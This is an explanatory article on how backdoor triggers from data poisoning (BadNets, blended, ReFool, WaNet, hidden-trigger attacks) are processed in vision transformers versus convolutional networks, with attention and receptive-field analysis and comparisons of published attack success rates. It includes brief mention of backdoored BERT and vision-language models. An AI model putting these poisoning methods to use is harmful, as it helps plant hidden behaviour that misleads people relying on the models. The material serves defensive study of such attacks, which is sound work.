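# How Backdoor Triggers Are Processed in Vision Transformers and in Convolutional Networks

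## What a backdoor is, and how the two architectures read an image

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary photographs about as accurately as a clean one, but it assigns photographs that carry the trigger to a class the attacker picked. The attacker usually does this by tampering with a small part of the model's training data, a method called data poisoning.

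Two families of neural network do most image classification. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) slide small filters across the image and combine local patterns into larger ones. Vision transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, cut the image into square pieces and let every piece exchange information with every other from the first layer on. An attacker can use the same poisoned images against either family, but information from a corner of the image reaches the final decision by different routes in each. Researchers have therefore asked whether transformers are easier or harder to backdoor than CNNs, and whether defences that work on one family also work on the other.

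### A white square in the corner

An attacker takes a training set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, picks 500 at random, pastes a small white square into the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". Someone then trains a classifier on the whole set. Most of the 500 pictures show something else, such as a dog or a truck, so the square is the only feature they share that predicts the label "airplane", and the network lowers its training error by relying on it. The trained classifier still labels a picture of a dog as a dog, but it labels the same picture as an airplane when the square is added.

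This is essentially the attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which gave the attack its name. For handwritten digits, their trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner was always dark in the original data, so that no clean image could set off the backdoor by accident. For traffic signs, their triggers included a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note.

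The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered, here 500 in 50,000, or 1%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, here "airplane". Clean accuracy is the accuracy on images without the trigger. The attacker needs it to stay close to that of a model trained on unaltered data, because a user who finds that the model performs poorly on clean images will not deploy it.

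Studies do not all compute the ASR in the same way. Images that already belong to the target class would count as successes with or without the trigger, so experimenters normally leave them out and test on all the other classes. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower measure. Its attacker tries to make the model classify images from one source class as one target class, such as mountain bikes as iPods, and the ASR counts only triggered images of the source class. The paper tests on ImageNet, a large benchmark whose validation set has 50 images per class, so the ASR for each pair of classes is based on 50 images, and the paper averages over ten pairs.

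Attacks also differ in how much the attacker controls and knows. Gu and colleagues consider a customer who outsources training, so the attacker controls the whole process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who adds a few images to the training set and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data.

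### The attacks that recur in the literature

BadNets uses a patch trigger, one that sits in a small region and overwrites the pixels there. If $x$ is the image, $p$ the trigger and $m$ a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, the triggered image is

$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Distributed triggers spread over the whole image instead, usually so faintly that a person looking through the training data would miss them.

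The oldest of these is the blended trigger of Chen and colleagues, who mix a second picture $k$ into the photograph $x$ to get $x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. For $k$ they used a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random pixels. The attacker can keep the blend ratio $\alpha$ low in the poisoned training images, which somebody might inspect, and raise it at test time.

In *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) disguise the trigger as a reflection in a window pane. Their attack, ReFool, adds a second photograph that has been dimmed, blurred or doubled, as real glass does. It uses many different reflections, so the network has to learn their general appearance instead of memorising one pattern. In the original attack, the poisoned images all come from the target class and keep their correct labels. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan,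 Lao and colleagues (2022) ran the attack on both architectures but changed the labels of the reflected images to the target class. This makes the attacker's job easier, because only the reflection explains a relabelled image's label.

WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) creates its trigger by moving an image's existing pixels, without adding any content. Nguyen and Tran draw random displacements on a coarse grid (4 by 4 in their experiments), interpolate them into a smooth field over the whole image, and warp every triggered image by that same field. When these were the only warped images in training, networks tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping, which a defender could find. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode", in which a further share of the training images receives a randomly disturbed version of the warp but keeps its true labels, so that the network must respond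 to the chosen warp and ignore similar ones. They warped 10% of the images as poison and 20% as noise, so a poisoning rate quoted for WaNet is ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two it covers.

All of these attacks leave the trigger in the training data, where a careful inspector could in principle find it. Those that change labels (dirty-label attacks, as opposed to clean-label ones) also leave pictures with visibly wrong labels. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, avoid both. They start from an image $t$ of the target class and an image $s$ of the source class, paste the patch trigger on $s$ to get $\tilde{s}$, and search for a poisoned image $z$ that solves

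$$\min_z \; \lVert f(z) - f(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - t \rVert_\infty < \epsilon .$$

Here $f$ gives the activations at an intermediate layer of a pre-trained network, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any pixel may change, to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The resulting image looks like a correctly labelled member of the target class, but its activations resemble those of a source image with the trigger on it. When a victim trains a classifier on these activations, the classifier learns to assign that region of feature space to the target class. The attacker first shows the real trigger at test time.

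The method depends on the victim keeping $f$ nearly unchanged. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sleeper Agent* that it fails on networks trained from scratch, and they built a different hidden-trigger attack for that case. When Subramanya and colleagues applied the original method to vision transformers, they froze the pre-trained network and trained only its last linear layer.

The poisoning rate can be misleading for clean-label attacks. Subramanya and colleagues add 600 poisoned images per source and target pair, which they report as 0.05% of the data. But all 600 carry the label of one class, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, so the poison enlarges the target class by nearly half. Comparing the 0.05% with a dirty-label attack at 1% therefore greatly understates how common the poison is within the target class.

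### How a convolutional network turns pixels into a label

A convolutional layer computes each of its outputs from a small window of its input. A filter, say a 5 by 5 grid of weights, multiplies the values in the window by its weights, sums the products, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Each filter produces one channel, a map of how strongly its pattern occurs at each place, and a layer has many filters. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so a pattern that moves three pixels to the left produces the same response three pixels to the left.

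The receptive field of an output is the part of the image that can influence it, and this part grows with depth. In Gu and colleagues' small digit network, each first-layer output depends on 5 by 5 pixels. A pooling step then averages neighbouring outputs two by two, and a second layer of 5 by 5 filters produces outputs that each depend on 14 by 14 pixels of the 28 by 28 image. Modern networks are far deeper, and in a ResNet-50, a standard model with 50 layers, the receptive field at the end nominally covers the whole image. The common description of CNNs as "local" therefore fits each step and the early layers, but the last layers can combine evidence from anywhere in the image.

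What comes out at the end is the final feature map, which for a ResNet-50 and a 224 by 224 image is a 7 by 7 grid with a vector $F_{ij}$ of 2,048 numbers at each position. Global average pooling takes the mean of these 49 vectors, and a linear classifier computes a score for each class $c$ from the mean:

$$\text{score}_c = b_c + w_c \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}.$$

This average gives every position the same weight, whatever the image contains. Older networks such as VGG, which still appear in backdoor experiments, lack this step and feed the whole feature map into fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position.

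### How a vision transformer turns pixels into a label

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, ViT. It cuts a 224 by 224 image into $224^2/16^2 = 196$ patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ colour values, which a learned matrix $E$ maps to a vector of fixed length, called a token. In ViT-Base, the size that most backdoor studies use, the token also has 768 entries.

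The word "patch" has two meanings here. A patch trigger is something the attacker pastes into the image, while an image patch is a cell of the model's grid, and the two need not line up. A 16 by 16 pixel square in the corner of the image fills exactly one image patch, so it is a grid-aligned trigger. The triggers of Saha and colleagues measure 30 by 30 pixels and are placed at random positions, so each one overlaps between four and nine image patches.

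The model adds a [CLS] token to the 196 patch tokens. This token starts from the same learned vector for every image, and the model later uses it to predict the class. The model also adds a learned position embedding to each token, a vector that marks the token's place in the grid. Attention has no other information about order, so without position embeddings a transformer would give the same answer however the image's patches were arranged.

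The tokens then pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 in ViT-Base, and in each layer self-attention moves information between them. From every token $z_i$ the layer computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ scores how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. With all queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the operation is

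$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the work that brought in the transformer for machine translation. The softmax exponentiates the scores of each token $i$ and divides them by their sum, which gives weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and add up to 1. Token $i$ then receives the average of all the values $v_j$ under these weights. Unlike the fixed 1/49 of global average pooling, the weights depend on the image, and a single token with a high enough score can take most of the total, which is why a trigger might come to dominate attention.

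Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and therefore its own pattern of weights. ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer, which work with vectors of length 64. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. A small two-layer network, the MLP, then transforms each token separately, without moving information between tokens.

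Neither step overwrites a token. With LN for a normalisation that rescales the numbers, and MSA for attention with several heads, a layer computes

$$z' = z + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')).$$

Each token is thus a running sum to which every layer contributes. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) calls this sum the residual stream, following work on language models, and treats it as a space in which particular directions represent particular features. After the last layer, a linear classifier takes only the [CLS] token, so the patches affect the prediction only through what attention has carried into that token.

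Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that a ViT has few assumptions about images built into it. Every convolutional layer is designed around locality and the two-dimensional layout of the image, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Because this takes a lot of data, they pre-trained it on up to 303 million images. They then fine-tuned it, which means replacing the final classifier and continuing the training on a smaller task. Backdoor studies mostly follow this routine and add the poisoned images during fine-tuning, after the model has been trained on millions of clean images, so a comparison with a CNN is fair only if the CNN had similar pre-training. Doan and colleagues, for instance, pre-trained both kinds of model on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images.

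### Variants

Several variants of these two designs appear in backdoor experiments. DeiT has essentially the same architecture as ViT, but its training recipe works on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, without a much larger dataset. Swin restricts attention to small windows of neighbouring patches and shifts the windows from layer to layer, so information spreads gradually, much as in a CNN. It has no [CLS] token and averages its final tokens instead. CaiT, from *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021), processes only the patch tokens for most of its depth and adds the [CLS] token for the last few layers, which only gather information into it.

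The remaining two are useful because each has only some of the features that ViT combines. PatchConv processes the image with convolutions and then uses a single attention step instead of global average pooling. In that step, a [CLS]-like token takes a weighted average of the positions. ResMLP splits the image into patches as a transformer does, but it has no attention and instead passes information between patches through a learned matrix whose entries are the same for every image. Attention and ResMLP's matrix are both forms of token mixing, which is any operation that moves information between patches.

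## What the designs predict about a trigger's path to the decision

A square in the corner of an image can change the predicted class only by changing the final classifier's input vector, which is the [CLS] token in a ViT and the pooled feature map in a ResNet. The formulas for these vectors show, without training a model, how strong the response to a small region must be to determine the predicted class.

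### How one token can take over attention

Take one attention head in one layer of a ViT with a 224 by 224 image. The [CLS] token divides its attention among 197 tokens, the 196 patches and itself. Suppose a grid-aligned trigger fills one patch and the other 196 tokens all get the same score. Only differences between scores matter in a softmax, so set the common score to 0 and the trigger's score to $s$. The trigger's share of the attention is then

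$$A = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 196}.$$

The trigger's share is 0.5% at $s = 0$, one half at $s \approx 5.3$ (where $e^s = 196$), and about 94% at $s = 8$. It rises this quickly because each extra unit of score multiplies the ratio of the trigger's share to the combined share of everything else by about 2.7.

Gaps of this size are plausible. In ViT-Base, each query and key has 64 entries, and attention divides their dot product by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ before the softmax. If the entries all have size 1, a key that points in the same direction as the query scores 64/8 = 8, and a key at right angles to it scores 0. Trained networks can have larger entries, and then a partial match is enough to produce such a gap.

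The assumption of equal scores elsewhere is unrealistic, because some tokens attract a lot of attention in clean models too. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) compares clean and backdoored versions of a model that processes both images and text. Most attention went to the start-of-text token in the clean model, but moved to the trigger word, "zzzz", in the backdoored one. The table gives the trigger's share when one other token holds half or 90% of the attention before the trigger's score rises.

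| Trigger's score above the ordinary tokens | All other scores equal | One other token holds 50% | One other token holds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 5.3 | 51% | 34% | 9% |
| 8 | 94% | 88% | 60% |

A strong competitor therefore raises the score the trigger needs, but only by a few units.

The calculation also covers just one head in one layer. ViT-Base has 144 heads, and each layer adds its output to what the [CLS] token already contains. The [CLS] token receives each patch's value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so a patch with 94% of the attention and a value vector near zero contributes almost nothing. Other patches can also copy information from the trigger in an early layer, and the [CLS] token can attend to those patches later. The trigger could then control the prediction even if the [CLS] token never gave it much attention.

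### How a few cells can shift an average

Because a ResNet weights all 49 cells of its final map equally, a trigger can gain influence there only by producing larger activations. If four cells respond to it, each must raise a channel by 49/4, or about 12, to raise that channel's pooled value by 1. The design allows this because the usual non-linearity, ReLU, passes on positive values unchanged, however large they are.

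The network can also spread the change across several channels, because a class's score sums over all 2,048. If 12 channels each rise by 1 in those four cells, and the classifier gives each a weight of 1 for the target class, the target's score also rises by about 1.

Both designs thus let a small region dominate. In a ViT, attention weights sum to one, so a larger weight on the trigger leaves less for the patches showing the dog. A ViT also normalises each token before computing the values, so a token's influence depends more on its attention weight than on the size of its activations. In a CNN, pooling leaves the dog's cells at full weight, so the trigger has to contribute more than they do.

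Attention can also work against the attacker. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *DF-LoGiT* that the locality of CNNs lets a trigger travel to the output along a narrow path, while global mixing in a ViT dilutes it among the other patches. In the table, a trigger with a score 3 above the rest stays a minor contributor, while one with a score 8 above them dominates. Which of these happens depends on how training changes the scores, not on the architecture alone.

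### How far a convolutional network can see

The assumed figure of four cells is on the low side, because each cell of the final map depends on much more than its own square of the image. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives theoretical receptive fields 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, all wider than a 224-pixel image.

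The theoretical field includes every pixel with any influence at all, however weak. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked how that influence is distributed. A pixel in the middle of the field can reach the output along many paths through the stacked filters, and a pixel at the edge has very few. In the simplest case, with $n$ layers of $k$ by $k$ filters whose weights are all equal, the influence follows a bell curve with standard deviation

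$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

For 50 layers of 3 by 3 filters, the theoretical field is 101 pixels wide and $\sigma$ is less than 6. Adding layers widens the theoretical field in proportion to $n$ but the bell curve only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. In a ResNet they trained to label street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150 during training. Training therefore partly determines the effective field, and training on poisoned data might change it too.

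In standard ImageNet models, the measured field is fairly wide. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) computed how sensitive the centre cell of the final 7 by 7 map was to each pixel, averaged this over many bird photographs and fitted a bell curve. The standard deviation was 62 to 65 pixels for ResNet-50 and about 60 for ResNet-101, although the theoretical field of ResNet-101 is more than twice as wide. (The paper's theoretical sizes, 427 and 971 pixels, are slightly smaller than those of Araujo and colleagues because the two groups used different implementations of ResNet.) On this curve, a 16-pixel square in the corner of the image has about 7% as much influence on the centre cell as one the same size in the middle.

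*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) seems to show a much narrower reach for ResNet-101. Half of the total pixel contribution to the central point of its last map came from 3.2% of the image area, and 99% came from about 22%. But the test images were 1,024 pixels wide, so a square with 3.2% of their area is 183 pixels wide and would cover two thirds of an ordinary 224-pixel image. In the same test on RepLKNet-31, a CNN with filters up to 31 by 31, half of the contribution came from 43% of the area and 99% came from 99% of it, so the reach of a CNN depends heavily on the size of its filters.

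*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* also found that RepLKNet relied more on object shape and less on texture than Swin did, and attributed this to the width of the effective receptive field rather than to attention itself. If a ViT and a ResNet react differently to a trigger, the cause could likewise be the distance over which they combine information. Separating this effect from that of attention requires a comparison that includes a large-filter CNN or a windowed transformer.

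The measured field also gives a better estimate than four cells. If every cell of a ResNet-50 has the field that Kim and colleagues measured at the centre, $\sigma$ is about two cells, because neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart. Summed over the map, the bell curve gives a small trigger the effect of about eight cells at full strength in the corner and about 21 in the middle of the image. The necessary rise per cell then falls from 12 units to about 6 for the corner and a little over 2 for the centre. These numbers are rough, since they come from small changes to clean images in a clean network, and a backdoored network may have learned a much stronger response. But they suggest that a CNN should respond more easily to a central trigger than to one in the corner. A ViT has no such built-in preference, because the [CLS] token can attend to any patch directly in the first layer.

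### Adversarial patches and the weak point in attention

The best evidence that a single patch can capture attention comes from adversarial patch attacks, which target trained models that nobody has tampered with. The attacker has access to the model and adjusts the patch's pixels until the model misclassifies the image. In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the trigger can be any pattern, such as a white square, because training teaches the model to respond to it.

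Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain why dot-product attention is vulnerable to such patches. In many heads, the queries form one cluster and the keys form another far from it. No key is then a good match for any query, so an attacker who moves one key towards the query cluster can make it the best match for almost all queries at once. In a simplified model, this was easier with large weights in the matrices that produce queries and keys, long vectors, and inputs whose average is far from zero. Trained transformers tend to have all three. For instance, the largest factor by which the combined query and key matrices stretch a vector was 0.8 in the first layer of an untrained ViT-Base, 61 after training, and 175 in DeiT-Base.

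They then put a 16 by 16 adversarial patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images, where it filled exactly one image patch and 0.5% of the picture. The table gives the remaining accuracy. For the last row, they added a term to the attacker's objective that raises the [CLS] token's score for the patch.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 80.6 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
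| Patch trained to cause errors | 49.0 | 3.1 | 16.8 |
| Same, plus the attention term | not applicable | 0.1 | 13.1 |

The transformers did far worse than the ResNet, but most of the difference existed without the attention term. The corner position also favours the ResNet. Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could hurt a CNN more, which fits the estimate of 21 cells against eight.

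A concurrent attack, Patch-Fool by Fu and colleagues, also tries to draw attention to the patch, but it maximises the attention weights after the softmax, whereas Lovisotto and colleagues maximise the scores before it. This matters because the softmax's gradient almost vanishes once one token has most of the weight. In the ViT and DeiT models, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. When both attacks used the same optimiser with momentum, ViT-Base's accuracy was 17.5% under Patch-Fool's objective and 0.1% under the score-based one. This comparison replaced Patch-Fool's optimiser and left out its method for choosing where to put the patch, so it tests only the objectives.

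These results show that one patch can redirect a transformer's attention, but not that a backdoor works this way. The small gradient suggests that it may not. Training a model on poisoned images also uses gradients, and if little gradient flows through the attention weights, the model may learn to recognise the trigger from the values and leave its attention pattern largely unchanged. Lovisotto and colleagues mention that the effect could hamper later stages of training, but they did not study it.

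### What theory predicts about learning a trigger

Theorists have studied how attention learns to pick out informative tokens, but mostly in very small transformers with text-like data, and they have largely left out backdoors and image patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) offers a way to find image patches, such as watermarks, that a ViT wrongly relies on, but lists a theoretical analysis of the problem as future work.

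*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) contains the closest match to a patch trigger. Its model learns a vector for each token in a vocabulary. After one training step, these vectors already line up with the output direction in proportion to how often the tokens appear in the data. If each sequence contains exactly one important token, the [CLS] vector must end up selecting all the important tokens, but in general it may also select irrelevant ones.

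A grid-aligned trigger resembles such an important token because it produces the same input vector in every poisoned image and always comes with the label "airplane". The match is imperfect because ordinary image patches almost never repeat exactly, so they do not form a vocabulary, and at a 1% poisoning rate 99% of the images contain no trigger.

Two other results help less. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) concerns tasks that, like detecting a patch trigger, require picking out a few relevant tokens, but it compares transformers with fully connected networks rather than with CNNs. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) analyzes how gradient descent divides attention between informative tokens and noise. It also covers a confusing token that is only weakly relevant, which is roughly what a trigger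 is in an image of a dog.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that attention changes first. In its one-layer transformer, the MLP first learned to classify correctly while the attention weights hardly moved. Attention and the MLP then changed together, making the classifier more confident. If fine-tuning a ViT on poisoned images works similarly, a backdoor could succeed before it is visible in the attention weights, and a short fine-tuning run might stop at that point. Fine-tuning differs, however, because it starts from attention weights that have already learned a lot from clean images.

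In language models, at least, attention does concentrate on the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines backdoored versions of BERT, a text transformer. Averaged over all heads, a trigger token received a weight of 0.125 and other tokens in the same text 0.037. In the top 1% of heads, the weights were 0.89 and 0.08. The effect is strong but confined to a few heads, so averaging hides most of it. On clean text, the attention looked normal.

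### Predictions that experiments can test

**Grid alignment.** When a 16 by 16 trigger fills an image patch, the resulting token is identical in every poisoned image. If the attacker moves the trigger by 8 pixels in both directions, it covers a quarter of each of four patches. The rest of each patch comes from the photograph, so the tokens vary between images. An aligned trigger should be easier for a ViT to learn, as Yuan, Zhou and colleagues argue in *You Are Catching My Attention*. The advantage should be largest when the trigger is small or there are few poisoned images. A CNN has no 16-pixel grid, so the shift should not affect how easily it learns the trigger.

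CNNs also have a grid, finer than a ViT's. Kim and colleagues found that neighbouring pixels can differ a lot in how much they influence a ResNet, because odd-width filters that move two pixels at a time cover some pixels more often than others. A trigger of one or two pixels might therefore work better in some positions than others. Moving an aligned trigger from one image patch to another should matter less for a ViT, since only the position embedding changes, and *PASTA* (2026) reports that such triggers still work in neighbouring patches.

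A distributed trigger, such as a faint picture blended over the whole image, changes every token a little, so attention has no single token to concentrate on. A CNN's average pooling picks up such a trigger easily. If all 49 cells respond, each needs to rise by only 1 unit, rather than 12, to move the average by 1. If concentrated attention is what makes transformers vulnerable, they should become less vulnerable relative to CNNs when the attacker switches from a patch to a blend. Blends may still work on transformers, because the [CLS] token also averages over many patches and small consistent changes add up there too. The abstract of *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* reports that ViTs process the two kinds of trigger differently. The type of distributed trigger may also matter. Lovisotto and colleagues cite earlier analyses that found ViTs rely mainly on coarse patterns, so triggers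 made of fine detail, such as a slight warp, should work less well on them than smooth ones.

Removing the one image patch that contains the trigger leaves nothing to activate the backdoor. If a defender drops 30% of patches at random, a grid-aligned trigger within one patch survives 70% of the time. A trigger spread over four patches survives intact only about 24% of the time, although part of it might be enough. A trigger distributed across the whole image should withstand dropping much better, since every remaining patch carries some of it. A ViT can leave out the dropped patches' tokens, whereas a CNN needs a value for every pixel and has to process whatever fills the gap.

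**Visibility in attention maps.** The softmax calculation suggests that a patch trigger should appear as a bright spot in the [CLS] token's attention map, and that a distributed trigger should not. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) found a similar effect in language models that accept images, whose attention moved progressively towards a visible trigger from layer to layer. But a trigger that works through the values, a few heads or other patches might leave an averaged map almost unchanged. A backdoored ViT with a high ASR and ordinary maps in every head would show that a backdoor doesn't need concentrated attention. A bright spot is weaker evidence that the backdoor relies on attention, because attention could shift to the trigger as a side effect of training while the decision depends on something else. Testing that requires changing the attention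 weights directly and checking whether the prediction changes.

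## The same poisoned data given to both architectures

Between 2022 and 2024, three research groups compared attack success rates in CNNs and vision transformers trained on the same poisoned images, and they drew different conclusions. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which extends their 2022 paper, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues concluded that the ViT is less robust than CNNs. Doan and colleagues found that attacks succeeded on at least 88% of triggered images in every network. Yuan and colleagues found DeiT somewhat more vulnerable than ResNets to a patch trigger, but far less vulnerable to a faint blended one.

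The experiments differ in almost every design choice, and these differences explain most of the disagreement.

| | Subramanya and colleagues | Doan and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
| CNNs | VGG16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | VGG11, ResNet-18, BiT | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 |
| Transformers | ViT-Base, CaiT | ViT, DeiT | DeiT-T, DeiT-S |
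| Poisoning rate | 0.05% | up to 10% | 10% |
| Training on the poisoned data | last layer only, 10 epochs | fine-tuning after pre-training on ImageNet-21k | fine-tuning for 1 epoch |
| Triggers | patch, hidden patch, warp | patch, single pixel, reflection, warp | patches, blended picture |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, GTSRB has 43 classes of German traffic signs, and TinyImageNet has 200 ImageNet classes at low resolution. BiT is a ResNet design that Google adapted for pre-training on very large datasets. DeiT-T and DeiT-S are the tiny and small versions of DeiT.

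### Training only the last layer

For all three attacks, Subramanya and colleagues froze the classifier's backbone, which is everything before its last layer, and trained only the last layer, with 600 poisoned images for each of the ten pairs of classes. They also tested PatchConv, which is a CNN with one attention step, and ResMLP, which has no attention.

| Network | Clean accuracy before the attack (%) | ASR, BadNets (%) | ASR, hidden trigger (%) | ASR, WaNet (%) | Average ASR (%) |
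|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.6 | 63.0 | 55.0 | 12.8 | 43.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 41.8 | 26.0 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.9 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| ViT-Base | 79.1 | 69.6 | 61.4 | 41.8 | 57.6 |
| CaiT | 82.3 | 68.7 | 81.6 | 29.3 | 59.9 |
| PatchConv | 82.1 | 46.2 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| ResMLP | 74.8 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |

Subramanya and colleagues call ViT the least robust architecture in their abstract, but CaiT has a higher average ASR, and they describe it as slightly less robust in the body of the paper. ViT-Base has the highest ASR under BadNets and WaNet, while CaiT has the highest under the hidden-trigger attack, by 20 points. ResMLP is the most robust network on average, but WaNet succeeds more often on it than on ResNet-18 or VGG16.

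Clean accuracy does not explain the ranking, since CaiT and PatchConv differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy but by 20 points in average ASR. PatchConv has about the same ASR as ResNet-50, so adding a single attention step at the end of a convolutional network doesn't seem to raise the ASR much. Pre-training is harder to rule out as a cause. Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that it may differ between architectures, and they consider comparisons among transformers more informative because those networks share a training recipe. The 18-point gap between ViT-Base and ResNet-50 may therefore be partly due to different training recipes.

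Another problem with the WaNet column is that clean accuracy rose after the attack, from 74.8% to 77.8% for ResMLP and from 79.1% to 80.8% for ViT-Base. Adding 600 poisoned images to 1.28 million can hardly improve a classifier by that much, so the WaNet runs probably differed from the baseline in some other way.

### How much the result depends on the pair of classes

The supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* gives the hidden-trigger attack's results for each of the ten pairs. ViT-Base's ASR ranged from 32% (can openers classified as cockatoos) to 84% (electric locomotives as tiger beetles), with a standard deviation of 15 points. ResNet-50's ranged from 6% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. With only 50 test images per pair, an ASR near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points from image sampling alone.

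The results vary so much between pairs that averages over ten could easily mislead, but both networks faced the same pairs, which allows a more sensitive comparison. ViT-Base had the higher ASR in nine pairs and tied in the tenth. The average difference was 27 points with a standard error of about 6, so the gap between these two networks under this attack is not due to the choice of pairs. ResNet-50 and PatchConv each had the higher ASR in five pairs, so the difference between them is indistinguishable from zero.

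The training runs may vary too. Subramanya and colleagues reported 83.9% for CaiT under the hidden-trigger attack in the 2022 version and 81.6% in 2024. CaiT's clean accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 82.3%, which suggests that they used different pre-trained weights or changed the set-up.

### What a frozen backbone can and cannot show

Let $h(x)$ be the vector that the frozen backbone passes to the last layer, and let $\delta(x) = h(\tilde{x}) - h(x)$ be the change that the trigger makes to it. The last layer scores class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h + b_c$. A triggered image from source class $s$ gets a higher score for the target class $t$ than for its own class when

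$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot\delta(x) \;>\; (w_s - w_t)\cdot h(x) + b_s - b_t .$$

The right-hand side is the lead that the correct class has on the clean image. Training on the poisoned data can change the weights $w$ and the offsets $b$, but not $h$ and therefore not $\delta$. The attack can only exploit a reaction to the trigger that the backbone already had after clean pre-training. A high ASR means that the trigger moves the features far and in a similar direction for different images.

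A frozen network cannot learn a new way to process the trigger. In a ViT, this means training cannot raise the attention score of the trigger's patches, so the trigger cannot come to dominate the [CLS] token through the mechanism described in the previous section. The high ASR of ViT-Base therefore shows that its clean features react strongly to an unfamiliar patch. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that this happens because self-attention preserves low-level image details deep into the network.

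They also tried to measure this reaction directly. They pasted a patch on a random half of the ImageNet images and trained a linear classifier on each network's features to tell the two halves apart. ViT had the highest accuracy and a high ASR, and ResMLP was lower on both. VGG16 did not fit the pattern, though the paper is inconsistent about how. According to the text, it had relatively high accuracy and a low ASR, but according to the figure caption, it had the lowest accuracy and one of the highest ASRs. Subramanya and colleagues do not consider the experiment conclusive.

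The hidden-trigger results also depend on how well the attacker's search finds poisoned images with the right features, and this search may work better on some architectures than on others. CaiT's 81.6% ASR could therefore come from an easier search, a stronger reaction to the trigger, or both.

A run without frozen weights shows how much the training protocol matters. Subramanya and colleagues trained ViT-Small and ResMLP from scratch on BadNets-poisoned ImageNet for 50 epochs, using five pairs of classes.

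| ASR under BadNets (%) | ViT-Small | ResMLP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last layer trained on poison | 69.0 | 27.0 | 42.0 |
| Whole network trained from scratch | 98.4 | 89.2 | 9.2 |

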